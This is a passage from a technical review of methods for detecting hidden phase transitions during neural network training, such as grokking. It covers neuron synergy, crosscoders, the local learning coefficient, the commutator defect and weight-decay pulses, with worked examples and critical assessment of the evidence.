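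Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, applied this to MLPs learning addition modulo 97. Because 250 neurons have too many combinations to check, they grouped the neurons into ten clusters and searched all combinations of clusters for the strongest synergy and redundancy. With a weight decay of 0.1, synergy rose, fell and rose again before declining as test accuracy increased. Clauw and colleagues divided this run into five phases. With a weight decay of 2, the fall and second rise disappeared.

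Synergy peaked early in the runs that generalized. Runs with weight decays of 10 and 50 had lower synergy and never generalized. The peak would be a useful early sign of generalization if the finding held up, but Clauw and colleagues call their results preliminary and say that more models and statistical tests are needed. The evidence that synergy plays a causal role is also limited. With a weight decay of 2, the most synergistic neurons generalized sooner when trained alone, but the remaining neurons performed similarly when trained alone.

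A network with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, divides its input space into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input. Local complexity measures how densely packed these regions are. Chou and colleagues report that Humayun and colleagues consistently saw it fall, rise and fall again in grokking runs. They also warn that researchers have to tune its settings for each architecture, and that it doesn't work for networks with smooth activation functions, which include many language models.

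The following timings come from different tasks and definitions of generalization, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Quantity | Event | Timing relative to generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy between neurons | First peak | Before, in the runs that generalized |
| Synchronization of Fourier components | Reaches its later level | About 1,700 steps before |
| Spectral entropy of activations | Rapid drop | About 1,000 steps before |
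| Critical dimension | Gradual fall | Before, during and after |
| Local intrinsic dimension | Starts to drop | At about the same time |
| Loops among the embeddings | Become prominent | About 1,000 steps after |
| Effective rank of the embedding matrix, in MLPs | Settles near its final value | 17,000 to 18,000 steps after |

These studies do not give a single date for the internal change. Someone who wants advance warning has to choose both a quantity to track and the feature of its curve that counts as a signal. A signal from any of the label-free measures would still not show what the network had learned.

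### Finding features first and naming them afterwards

Crosscoders provide more information about what has changed. They extend sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, which researchers interpret by looking at the inputs that activate it most. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints. Separate dictionaries would be hard to compare, because feature 12 in one might not correspond to feature 12 in another.

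1. For each piece of text, the crosscoder combines the activations x_c from every checkpoint c into a single list of feature strengths f_i, most of them zero.
2. It reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from the same strengths, but with a separate direction d_i^c for each feature i at each checkpoint.
3. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the features used: Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖d_i^c‖, where x̂_c is the reconstruction.

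The penalty shrinks a feature's direction towards zero in any checkpoint where the feature is missing. With two checkpoints, the later one's share of the total length measures how much the feature belongs to that checkpoint. If the lengths are 0.2 and 1.8, the share is 0.9, so the feature belongs mostly to the later checkpoint.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with about 16,000 features on checkpoints of three language models, each with about a billion parameters. They selected the checkpoints using accuracy on subject-verb agreement and the similarity of middle-layer activations across training. In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. In OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations continued to change up to 3 trillion.

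A feature can be present without mattering for the task, so Bayazit and colleagues also estimated what would happen if they deleted it. Suppose a model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.1. If deleting a feature changes these to 0.5 and 0.25, the correct verb's advantage falls from 8 to 1 to only 2 to 1. On the logarithmic scale that the researchers use, the effect is ln 4, or about 1.4. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect. Some features from Pythia had the following shares:

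| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues see a progression from particular pieces of words towards more general grammatical categories, which nobody had to list in advance. The feature for "man" mattered early and late but hardly at all in between. Three checkpoints are too few to show whether the model stopped using it for a while or the crosscoder divided up the activations awkwardly.

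The crosscoder uses no task labels, but estimating each feature's effect requires a correct and an incorrect verb for every sentence. The researchers interpreted only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. They also included each model's final checkpoint and chose the others from the completed run, so they could date changes only after training ended. In principle, researchers could train a crosscoder on the latest few checkpoints during a run. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes a related use in which researchers follow each feature's direction as a model learns one task after another.

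For the agent among the coloured spheres, a crosscoder might find a feature that responds to the other bot's position and appears only in later checkpoints. That would be a strong hint that the agent had begun to follow the bot, even if nobody had suspected it. But the agent might track the bot's position from early in training and only later use it to decide where to go. The feature would then be present at every checkpoint, and only its effect on the agent's actions would change. To measure that effect as Bayazit and colleagues do, someone would have to specify a right and a wrong action in each situation, with particular goals in mind.

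## The local learning coefficient

Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) without specifying a right action, a component or a goal in advance. Supporters of developmental interpretability use the LLC as their main tool for finding transitions.

### Complexity as a volume

Changing a weight that a network doesn't use leaves the loss the same, while even a small change to a weight it relies on raises the loss. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to measure complexity, based on the volume of nearby weights that still give a low loss.

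Suppose w* is a local minimum of the loss L, a point from which no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Here L is the average loss over everything the data source could produce, not only the training examples. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most L(w*) + ε. As ε gets smaller, the volume shrinks roughly like a power of ε:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC, and c is a constant. (Some minima add a logarithmic factor, which leaves λ unchanged.) Informally, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the permitted error halves.

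With a single weight w, the volume is the length of an interval, so we can work out two cases by hand. Both losses below have their minimum at w = 0.

| Loss | Weights with loss at most ε | Length at ε = 0.01 | Length at ε = 0.0001 | Shrinks by a factor of | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10, which is 100^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 0.63 | 0.2 | 3.2, which is 100^(1/4) | 1/4 |

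The loss w⁴ is flatter near zero than w², so a larger fraction of the nearby weights stays below the threshold when it drops, and the LLC is lower. Multiplying the loss by a constant makes it steeper but doesn't change the LLC. With a loss of 100w², both intervals of weights below the threshold are ten times shorter than for w², but the second is still a tenth of the first, so the LLC is still 1/2.

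If each weight has its own term in the loss, the weights' contributions to the LLC add up. For example, a network with three weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ has an LLC of 3/4; the unused third weight contributes nothing. If all d weights in a model have quadratic terms like w², its LLC is d/2. Neural networks usually have a lower LLC because they contain redundant weights.

Two different goals can have the same LLC. For example, the hypothetical agent that scores objects by adding a weight r for red and a weight c for crosses must give red crosses a score of 1. If its training loss is (r + c − 1)², the weights with loss below ε form a strip around the line r + c = 1. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so the LLC is 1/2 everywhere on the line. Training could therefore turn an agent that pursues red things into one that pursues crosses without changing the LLC. The LLC can reveal a change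 of goal only if the complexity of the solution also changes.

### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate how much the loss rises when the weights wander a little:

λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

Here L_n is the average loss on n examples, and the expectation E is over weights w drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The first term in the exponent favours low loss, and the second keeps the weights close to the checkpoint w*. The inverse temperature β controls the strength of the first term, and γ controls the strength of the second.

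Without the γ term, this gives the right answer for both cases worked by hand. For a loss of w², the average loss under this distribution is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4.

For a real network, researchers draw the weights with a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

1. Start at the checkpoint.
2. Take a small step that lowers the loss on a random batch of data, add a pull back towards the checkpoint, and add random noise.
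3. Repeat this many times in several independent chains, recording the loss at each step.
4. Subtract the checkpoint's own loss from the average and multiply by nβ.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 20 chains of 200 steps for their language model. The theoretically recommended β is 1/ln n, but they replaced n with the batch size of 100, which makes nβ about 21.7. They set γ to 100, although their table of settings lists 200. Estimating the coefficient at all the checkpoints of this small model took about 200 hours on one A100 GPU.

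These settings make the estimate depend on how steep the loss is, even though the true LLC doesn't. With nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, a weight with a loss of w² contributes only 0.15 to the estimate instead of 0.5, because the pull towards the checkpoint keeps the weight too close to it. With a loss of 100w², it contributes 0.49.

The estimates also shift with β, though in theory they shouldn't. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) therefore compares only checkpoints of one model, estimated with the same settings, and assumes that this removes the distortion. The noise can also hide real structure. In *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026), researchers added a narrow bump to the otherwise flat surface on which their data lay. In theory a bump of any height matters, but the estimate hardly moved until the height reached 1.

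The method can be accurate on models where the true value is known. Lau and colleagues confirmed this for linear networks with up to 100 million weights. In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) recovered 99% of the true value on average across 14 small linear models, though they had tuned the sampler using the known values.

A more basic problem is that the definition requires a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is almost never at one. If lower losses are nearby, the sampler drifts towards them and the estimate can become negative. For example, if the loss is w² and the checkpoint is at w = 1, the same settings give an estimate of about −11, which makes no sense as a measure of how fast a volume shrinks.

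Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by making the pull towards the checkpoint strong enough. They find it surprising that this works far from a minimum and leave the explanation as an open problem. Elliott and colleagues, who adapted the estimator to reinforcement-learning agents, also justify its interpretation only near a local minimum. A curve of LLC estimates during training is therefore best treated as an empirical signal that may not equal the LLC as defined.

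### When a more complex solution takes over

The reason to expect stages comes from Bayesian statistics, in which a learner updates probabilities over all possible weights as examples arrive. The probability of the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is its free energy. For a large number of examples n,

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

The first term is a penalty for errors and grows in proportion to n. The second is a penalty for complexity and grows much more slowly. A simple solution with a higher loss can therefore have the lower free energy at first and lose to a more complex, more accurate one later. If solution 1 is the simpler one, the switch comes at the critical sample size n for which

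n(L₁ − L₂) = (λ₂ − λ₁) ln n.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) gives numbers for this formula. Its toy model must represent six features in two dimensions. One solution arranges five of them as the corners of a pentagon, and another arranges all six as a hexagon. The hexagon constrains three weights that the pentagon leaves free, which raises the LLC by 3 × 1/2, from 7 to 8.5. The hexagon also has a lower loss, 0.04819 compared with 0.06874 for the pentagon.

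| Examples | Free energy of the pentagon | Free energy of the hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.1 | 44.0 |
| 445 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 |

These figures favour the pentagon by about 130 to 1 at 100 examples and the hexagon by about 27,000 to 1 at 1,000. The formula leaves out smaller terms that could move the crossing point, but the switch would still be abrupt, even though both free energies change smoothly.

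Mathematicians have proved the free energy formula for Bayesian learning under certain technical conditions, but it is only an analogy for gradient descent. Bayesian learning uses a distribution over all possible weights and updates it as the number of examples grows, whereas gradient descent follows a single path and may use the same examples throughout. No theorem justifies substituting the number of training steps for n, the number of examples in the formula. However, Chen and colleagues found that both kinds of learning produced rapid transitions in small networks, with sudden changes in the estimated LLC.

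The analogy between Bayesian learning and training fails for grokking. The memorizing and general solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly, so if the general one has the lower LLC, a Bayesian learner with enough data should prefer it without delay. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) accept this in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They use the LLC to rank the solutions and attribute the timing of the switch to the dynamics of training.

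*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tests a formula from the study of chemical reactions, in which the waiting time before a transition depends exponentially on a difference in free energy. In one of its two experiments, the transition times fell into three clusters, which the researchers suspected was partly due to how they detected transitions.

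### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues tested whether changes in the LLC coincided with changes that researchers could recognize. They trained two models. One was a language model with about 3 million weights and two layers of attention heads, trained on ordinary text. The other was a transformer with about 50,000 weights that learned a form of linear regression. It was given several input-output pairs produced by a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and had to predict the output for a new input. The rule changed with each sequence, so the model had to infer it from the examples.

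They estimated the LLC at each checkpoint, smoothed the curve and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed boundaries between stages at plateaus, meaning checkpoints where the slope was zero, or was closest to zero and within a small tolerance of it. Once the smoothing, tolerance and checkpoint spacing are fixed, a program can place the boundaries without further judgement, but different settings can give different boundaries.

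The procedure divided each run into five stages. Hoogland and colleagues then looked for changes in behaviour or structure within each stage. In the language model, they found the following.

| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use information about position |
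| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Two second-layer heads became induction heads, and the model got better at using earlier text |
| LM5 | 17,000 onwards | Nothing significant found |

Some of these matches are close. At about the boundary between LM1 and LM2, the model's predictions came nearest to the statistics of token pairs. Deleting the positional information made almost no difference before that boundary and began to raise the loss after it. The division between LM3 and LM4 is less clear, since they cover two parts of the same circuit and the heads in LM3 kept developing during LM4. The LLC fell during LM3, and nobody has explained why the model became simpler while it was building a new circuit.

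In the regression model, the matches were these.

| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | The model learned to predict zero, the best guess without any examples |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | It learned to infer the rule from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | It got worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in the last normalization layer fell to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | Both changes continued, and the loss of weights spread to earlier layers |
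| LR5 | 320,000 onwards | Nothing significant found |

LR3 and LR4 are the most interesting stages for anyone worried about goals. The model kept improving on typical sequences while it got worse on unusual ones, a change that average performance can hide. The LLC fell sharply during both stages. Hoogland and colleagues suspect this was partly because the network had become insensitive to many of its weights. But the start of LR3 was also clearly visible in the ordinary loss, so a researcher could have noticed that change without the LLC.

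Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments with five random seeds. The regression model went through the same five stages every time. The language model always went through LM1 to LM4, but in three of the five runs LM5 split into further stages. LLC estimates late in training were noisy, and they draw no conclusions from the extra stage boundaries.

They also compared the LLC with the largest eigenvalue and the trace (the sum of all eigenvalues) of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In the regression model, these statistics revealed only one of the four boundaries. They rose with the LLC early in LR2 but began to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising. This result is less decisive than it sounds because the boundaries came from the LLC, so the Hessian statistics could only match or miss them,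 and because the comparison covers only one of the two models.

The evidence that the stages are meaningful is decent but not strong. Hoogland and colleagues placed the boundaries without using knowledge of the circuits, and eight of the ten stages contained a change they could describe. But they looked for changes after drawing the boundaries, and they had chosen a language model architecture whose circuits earlier researchers had studied. Language models are always changing a lot early in training, so some changes would probably also fall between boundaries placed at random. A comparison with random boundaries would have been useful.

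The boundaries also gave no advance warning of the changes in behaviour, since they came at about the same time, and smoothing the whole curve uses checkpoints from after each boundary. Some hidden progress came before its stage. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to pass information to one another during LM2, before any measurable change in what they attended to. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to produce plateaus, and they leave to future work whether changes in the LLC are causally linked to changes in structure.

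### The LLC of a single attention head

An LLC computed for a whole model can't show where a change happened. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) addressed this by sampling only the weights of one head and holding all other weights fixed. They applied the method to the same kind of two-layer language model.

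The heads' LLC curves looked alike early in training and then diverged. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the kinds of head they had identified separately, such as induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token. Most of the remaining heads memorized multigrams, which are common token sequences that may have gaps. In the second layer, the heads with the highest final LLCs tended to have memorized the most multigrams. Heads with low LLCs tended to follow simple rules, such as closing an open bracket.

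They could also estimate the LLC on different data. The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on general text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. This suggested it had specialized in patterns common in code. Deleting each head in turn supported the idea, because removing this one did the most harm to predictions involving punctuation and special characters.

In another test, Wang and colleagues estimated each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which can produce only simple patterns. The LLCs of the first-layer multigram heads dropped relative to their LLCs on ordinary text. This was unexpected, because these heads seemed to handle multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads were forgetting simple patterns and starting to help second-layer heads with harder ones. To test this, they disrupted what the first-layer multigram heads passed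 to a second-layer bracket-matching head. From about the expected point in training, the disruption worsened that head's predictions for nested brackets. By the end of training, it had little effect on brackets that weren't nested.

This is probably the best example so far of finding a change first and explaining it afterwards, since the researchers could use the LLC curves to identify particular heads and decide what to test. They still had to choose the data. For the agent among the coloured spheres, researchers might estimate LLCs on episodes in which the other bot takes a wrong route, but they would first have to suspect that the bot mattered.

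### Results on grokking

Networks that learn modular addition are a useful check because researchers know what changes inside them. In *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition* (2023), Panickssery and Vaintrob found that the LLC grew in proportion to the modulus in networks that had generalized, but roughly with the square of the modulus in networks that had only memorized. One would expect this if only memorizing requires storing each pair of inputs separately. The LLC also seemed to track memorization and generalization during training, even though the estimates used only training data.

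Cullen and colleagues followed 100 runs on addition modulo 53, using a two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs. The average LLC rose to a peak during the plateau in validation accuracy, then fell as accuracy improved, so the peak might serve as a warning of the main rise in accuracy. However, the Hessian trace, a simpler curvature statistic, peaked at about the same time and followed the LLC closely until the networks had generalized. After that, the LLC kept falling while the trace rose. The LLC therefore added little to the trace for detecting this transition.

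The theory also does not clearly explain the fall. For a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, Cullen and colleagues' formulas give an LLC of at most about 27,000 for a memorizing solution and about 81,000 for a typical general one, which suggests that the LLC should rise. But the first figure rests on the assumption that only the last layer can change, and the second on the assumption that every hidden neuron does distinct work. The two are therefore hard to compare, and the observed fall remains mainly an empirical finding.

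The LLC gives a less distinct signal in other experiments. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tracked the LLC alongside the number of features a sparse autoencoder found in the network. On addition modulo 53, the feature count dropped sharply when the network generalized. The LLC declined smoothly after an initial rise, so it did not clearly show when the network generalized, even though the two measures were strongly correlated (0.91).

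Shirodkar and Narayanan trained 30 networks on sparse parity and found that the LLC levelled off while the networks grokked. Over the same period, the smallest singular value of a hidden layer's activations fell by about seven orders of magnitude. The singular value was also about 130 times faster to compute in this setting, since each LLC estimate needed 4,400 passes through the network. In transformers that learned modular addition, their LLC estimates showed no clear trend with network width. Sampling nine times longer didn't help, because most of the variation came from differences between seeds. Cullen and colleagues, however, had found that the final LLC grew steadily with width. The architectures and sampling settings differed, so an LLC result from one setup may not carry over to another.

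### The challenge from toy models

*You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, a post that introduced these methods to a wider audience, presents LLC estimation as a first generation of tools for detecting phase transitions. A 2026 forum post tested whether LLC estimation could do this in toy models of superposition, small networks like the one that Chen and colleagues studied. The expected transition was a sudden jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, from about 1.81 to 2.00, as the network began to fully use its two dimensions.

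Only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings showed the expected plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC was consistently higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But it did not respond to the emergence of individual features, which happened much earlier, at around step 700.

The more damaging result came from varying how often the input features were zero. When they were zero only 30% of the time, the network stored two features, one for each dimension, and there was no jump. The LLC still drifted about three times as much as in the standard setting, where features were zero 70% of the time. The post concludes that the LLC mostly follows general changes during training and is useful only for confirming what other measures show.

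The first finding mainly shows that a tidy curve from one seed, including the single grokking run of Bereska and colleagues, is weak evidence about what usually happens. If a network never makes the jump, the absence of one in the LLC is not a flaw in the measure.

The drift is harder to dismiss, because a useful measure should stay constant when nothing relevant changes. But a network that learns to store two features is learning something, so its complexity should change even without a jump. The two settings also use different data, which changes the size and steepness of the loss. Steepness can affect the estimate even when the true LLC is the same, as the example with w² and 100w² showed, so some of the threefold difference may come from the sampler.

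Hoogland and colleagues' method looks for plateaus, so it also doesn't treat drift itself as a transition. A large but steady drift might contain no plateaus, but the method could still find boundaries in runs without the jump. To test this, researchers could apply the same plateau rule, with settings chosen in advance, to many runs with and without the jump and count the boundaries in each group. If the counts were similar, the boundaries would give researchers little reason to examine one part of training rather than another.

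## Signals from perturbing the training run

Researchers estimate the LLC by perturbing a copy of the weights and recording how much the loss rises. Two newer methods perturb the training process instead. One swaps the order of two updates and compares the resulting weights. The other briefly changes the weight decay and records how much earlier or later the network generalizes.

### Swapping two updates

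Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measured how much the order of two updates matters at a given checkpoint. Starting from the checkpoint's weights θ, one takes a gradient step on batch A and then another on batch B:

θ_AB = θ − η g_A(θ) − η g_B(θ − η g_A(θ))

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients on two random batches of training data, and η is a step size of 0.001. Starting again from θ and using batch B first gives θ_BA. The commutator defect is the distance between the two results, divided by the sizes of the two steps:

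D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ · ‖η g_B‖)

Suppose a network has a single weight w, which starts at 0. Batch A has a loss of ½(w − 1)² and pulls w towards 1, while batch B has a loss of ½(w + 1)² and pulls it towards −1. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, updating on A and then B moves w to 0.1 and then to −0.01. In the other order, w moves to −0.1 and then to 0.01. The results differ by 0.02 and each first step has size 0.1, so the defect is 0.02/(0.1 × 0.1) = 2.

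Xu treats the defect as an indicator, one that takes little compute, of how strongly the loss curves around the checkpoint, but the defect also depends on the size of the gradients. If the two batches pulled towards 0.1 and −0.1 instead, the losses would curve as before, but the gradients would be ten times smaller and the defect would be 20. Gradients usually shrink as a network fits its training data, so part of any rise in the defect after memorization may come from smaller gradients rather than from curvature.

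For small steps, θ_AB − θ_BA is approximately η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), where H_A and H_B are the Hessians of the two batch losses. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) separately derives this term, which mathematicians call a Lie bracket. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) adds that higher-order terms matter at realistic learning rates.

The defect is also computed with plain gradient steps, whereas Xu's networks were trained with AdamW, which carries averages of past gradients from one step to the next. According to *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026), this memory makes the effect of data order proportional to the learning rate instead of its square. The defect therefore probes the loss near a checkpoint but doesn't measure how much data order affects the actual run.

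Xu measures the defect at regular intervals, each time taking the median over several pairs of batches. The signal fires when this median first exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, the median of the first three measurements.

### How early the signal fires

Xu first tried this on transformers learning operations modulo 97. In all 12 main-experiment runs that generalized, the signal fired 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%.

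In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu extended the test to two language-like tasks. In SCAN, a network must turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it must state how deeply nested each bracket in a string is after training on only 50 strings. Xu varied the learning rate widely and counted a run as having generalized once test accuracy stayed at or above 98% for three consecutive evaluations.

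On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs generalized. The signal fired beforehand in 11 of those 12 and never fired in the twelfth. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs generalized, and the signal fired beforehand in all 15. In some runs it fired long before the network generalized. In the slowest SCAN run, the signal fired at step 3,000 and the network generalized at step 115,000.

But much of the lead comes from the strict definition of generalization. For six of these runs, Xu also recorded when test accuracy first reached 95%.

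| Run | Signal fires | Accuracy first reaches 95% | Accuracy stays at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, seed 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 |
| Dyck, seed 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| Dyck, seed 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 |
| SCAN, seed 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 6,500 |
| SCAN, seed 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| SCAN, seed 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 7,200 |

With the looser definition, the average lead on Dyck falls from about 4,700 steps to 800. Even 800 steps overstates the warning, because a network at 95% has already made most of its visible improvement. In another Dyck run, with a very high learning rate, accuracy first crossed 98% at step 900, just as the signal fired. It then fluctuated around that level and settled above it only at step 11,900, so the lead in Xu's results is 11,000 steps.

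Xu also fitted a power law to the leads, with t_grok as the step at which a run generalizes:

lead time = C · t_grok^α

The exponent α was 1.27 for modular arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck. Xu concludes from this that slower runs give proportionally more warning. The Dyck exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so it is compatible with 1, which would make the lead a fixed share of the run.

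A signal unrelated to the network could produce a similar law. Suppose an alarm always goes off at step 1,000. For runs that generalize at steps 2,000, 10,000 and 100,000, the leads are 1,000, 9,000 and 99,000 steps, and a power law fitted to them has an exponent of about 1.17. The law also fails for slow runs. The SCAN formula, 0.149 · t_grok^1.18, gives a lead of about 140,000 steps for the run that generalized at step 115,000, so the signal would have had to fire before training began.

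The signal also doesn't indicate when a network will generalize. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, it appeared at step 1,500, but one network generalized at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

### Runs that never generalize

A rise in the defect past the tenfold threshold does not reliably predict generalization. In the modular arithmetic experiments, networks trained on two of the six operations never generalized, yet their defect rose to between 30 and 47 times its baseline. Networks that did generalize reached at least 513 times the baseline, so the two groups are easy to separate afterwards, but Xu reports that their curves overlap early in training. The defect also grew in networks that trained without weight decay and did not generalize.

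Xu concludes that a rising defect is necessary for generalization but not sufficient. The SCAN run that generalized without a signal is an exception to the claim of necessity, at least under this onset rule. Modular arithmetic may provide many more exceptions. Xu trained networks on the four learnable operations at six learning rates with three seeds each (72 runs) and reports generalization on all four at every rate, but only 43 runs had a detectable onset and entered the lead-time fit. At the highest learning rates, the defect rose little and the networks generalized almost at once.

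The SCAN and Dyck experiments don't show how common false alarms are. Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but by this Xu means that none of the controls generalized. A false alarm would be a control in which the signal fired, and Xu doesn't report how many of those there were.

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) measures a different kind of order dependence, the share of each epoch's cumulative gradient norm that depends on the order of the examples. In networks learning arithmetic modulo 9,973, this share was about 85% under all four orderings tested, but only two of them led to generalization. Strong order dependence by itself evidently doesn't predict generalization.

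False alarms are a problem for other signals too. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tracked the probabilities a network gave the correct answers on 100 training examples. Their signal is the error of a simple linear model of how those probabilities change over a short window. A threshold of five times the baseline detected all five test runs that grokked, but it also gave false alarms in 11 of the 12 that didn't. A stricter rule, requiring two consecutive windows above ten times the baseline, detected four of the five and gave false alarms in six of the 12. Noise added during windows with a high signal made training deviate about three times as far as noise added at other times, so the signal seems to mark fragile periods.

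Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, shows that a long lead can be misleading. One label-free measure gave 34,200 steps of warning in validation, then failed a test whose rules Howe had fixed in advance. It raised alarms in new runs that could not generalize, and had mostly been detecting the experimenter's own interventions. The commutator defect has not passed a test of this kind.

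No other researcher seems to have reproduced the results either. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026), the signal preceded generalization in all 42 conditions in which networks learned two or three operations at once, but that paper is by the same researcher. Truong mentions the defect alongside other recent detectors but does not replicate the results.

### Changing the defect on purpose

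If the defect helps cause generalization, raising it should make networks generalize sooner. Xu tested this by retraining networks from the same initial weights and either pushing the weights along the direction in which θ_AB and θ_BA differ or adding noise at right angles to the gradient. To get the opposite effect, Xu removed the part of each gradient outside the few directions along which the weights had mainly moved in an earlier run.

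| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push along the difference | No effect | Did not generalize in the time allowed | 1,500 steps instead of 2,900 |
| Added noise | No effect | 8,500 steps, against 9,500 to 17,500 | About 40% faster |
| Gradient restricted to the main directions | Did not generalize | 28,500 steps | 4,500 steps |

The speed-up on SCAN is weak evidence. Xu reports it as 32% relative to the fastest ordinary run, but the perturbed run took 8,500 steps, only about 11% fewer than the ordinary run's 9,500. The Dyck result is stronger, though ordinary Dyck runs at this learning rate took from 2,900 to 7,500 steps depending on the seed.

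The last row looks more consistent, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the defect. In modular arithmetic, restricting the gradient to 16 random directions also prevented generalization, presumably because 16 directions out of about 290,000 leave a network almost no room to learn. Partial restriction is more informative. Removing three quarters of the gradient outside the main directions delayed generalization by 600 to 800 steps, while doing the same with random directions changed the timing by less than 50. So the networks need to move outside the main directions, but a high defect may just be a symptom of that movement.

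### Brief changes in weight decay

Lin and Wang perturbed training for longer and tracked the effects until the run ended. They used networks that had fitted their training data but still performed at chance on the test data.

1. Every 25 epochs along this plateau, they took the complete state of training, including the optimizer's memory and the state of the random number generator.
2. From each saved state, they started ten new branches. Five had slightly higher weight decay for 500 epochs and five had slightly lower weight decay, with changes of 0.05 to 0.25.
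3. They then restored the original weight decay and continued each branch until it generalized or reached epoch 40,000.
4. They recorded how much earlier or later each branch reached a given test accuracy than the undisturbed run.

These pulses are mild. In parity matching, the strongest pulse raised the weight decay by only 5% from its usual value of 5. At the learning rate of 0.001, this would shrink the weights by an extra 12% over the pulse's 500 epochs if nothing restored them.

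For each starting point, Lin and Wang checked whether the shift in timing was proportional to the strength of the pulse. They fitted a straight line to the five responses in each direction and corrected its R², the share of variation the line explains, for chance. Five responses in random order give an average R² of 1/4, so the corrected value is (R² − 1/4)/(3/4), which averages 0 by chance and is 1 for a perfect line. The following invented shifts, in epochs, show the difference.

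| Increase in weight decay | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Corrected R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pulse | −200 | +150 | −50 | +300 | −100 | −0.23 |
| Late pulse | −40 | −90 | −120 | −170 | −200 | 0.99 |

The real responses changed in roughly this way. In the parity-matching run that generalized at around epoch 9,600, pulses before about epoch 5,000 had erratic effects. Starting somewhere between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, stronger increases consistently made generalization happen earlier, and stronger decreases delayed it. At that point, test accuracy was still at chance, and neither the weight norm nor the restricted loss showed a clear change.

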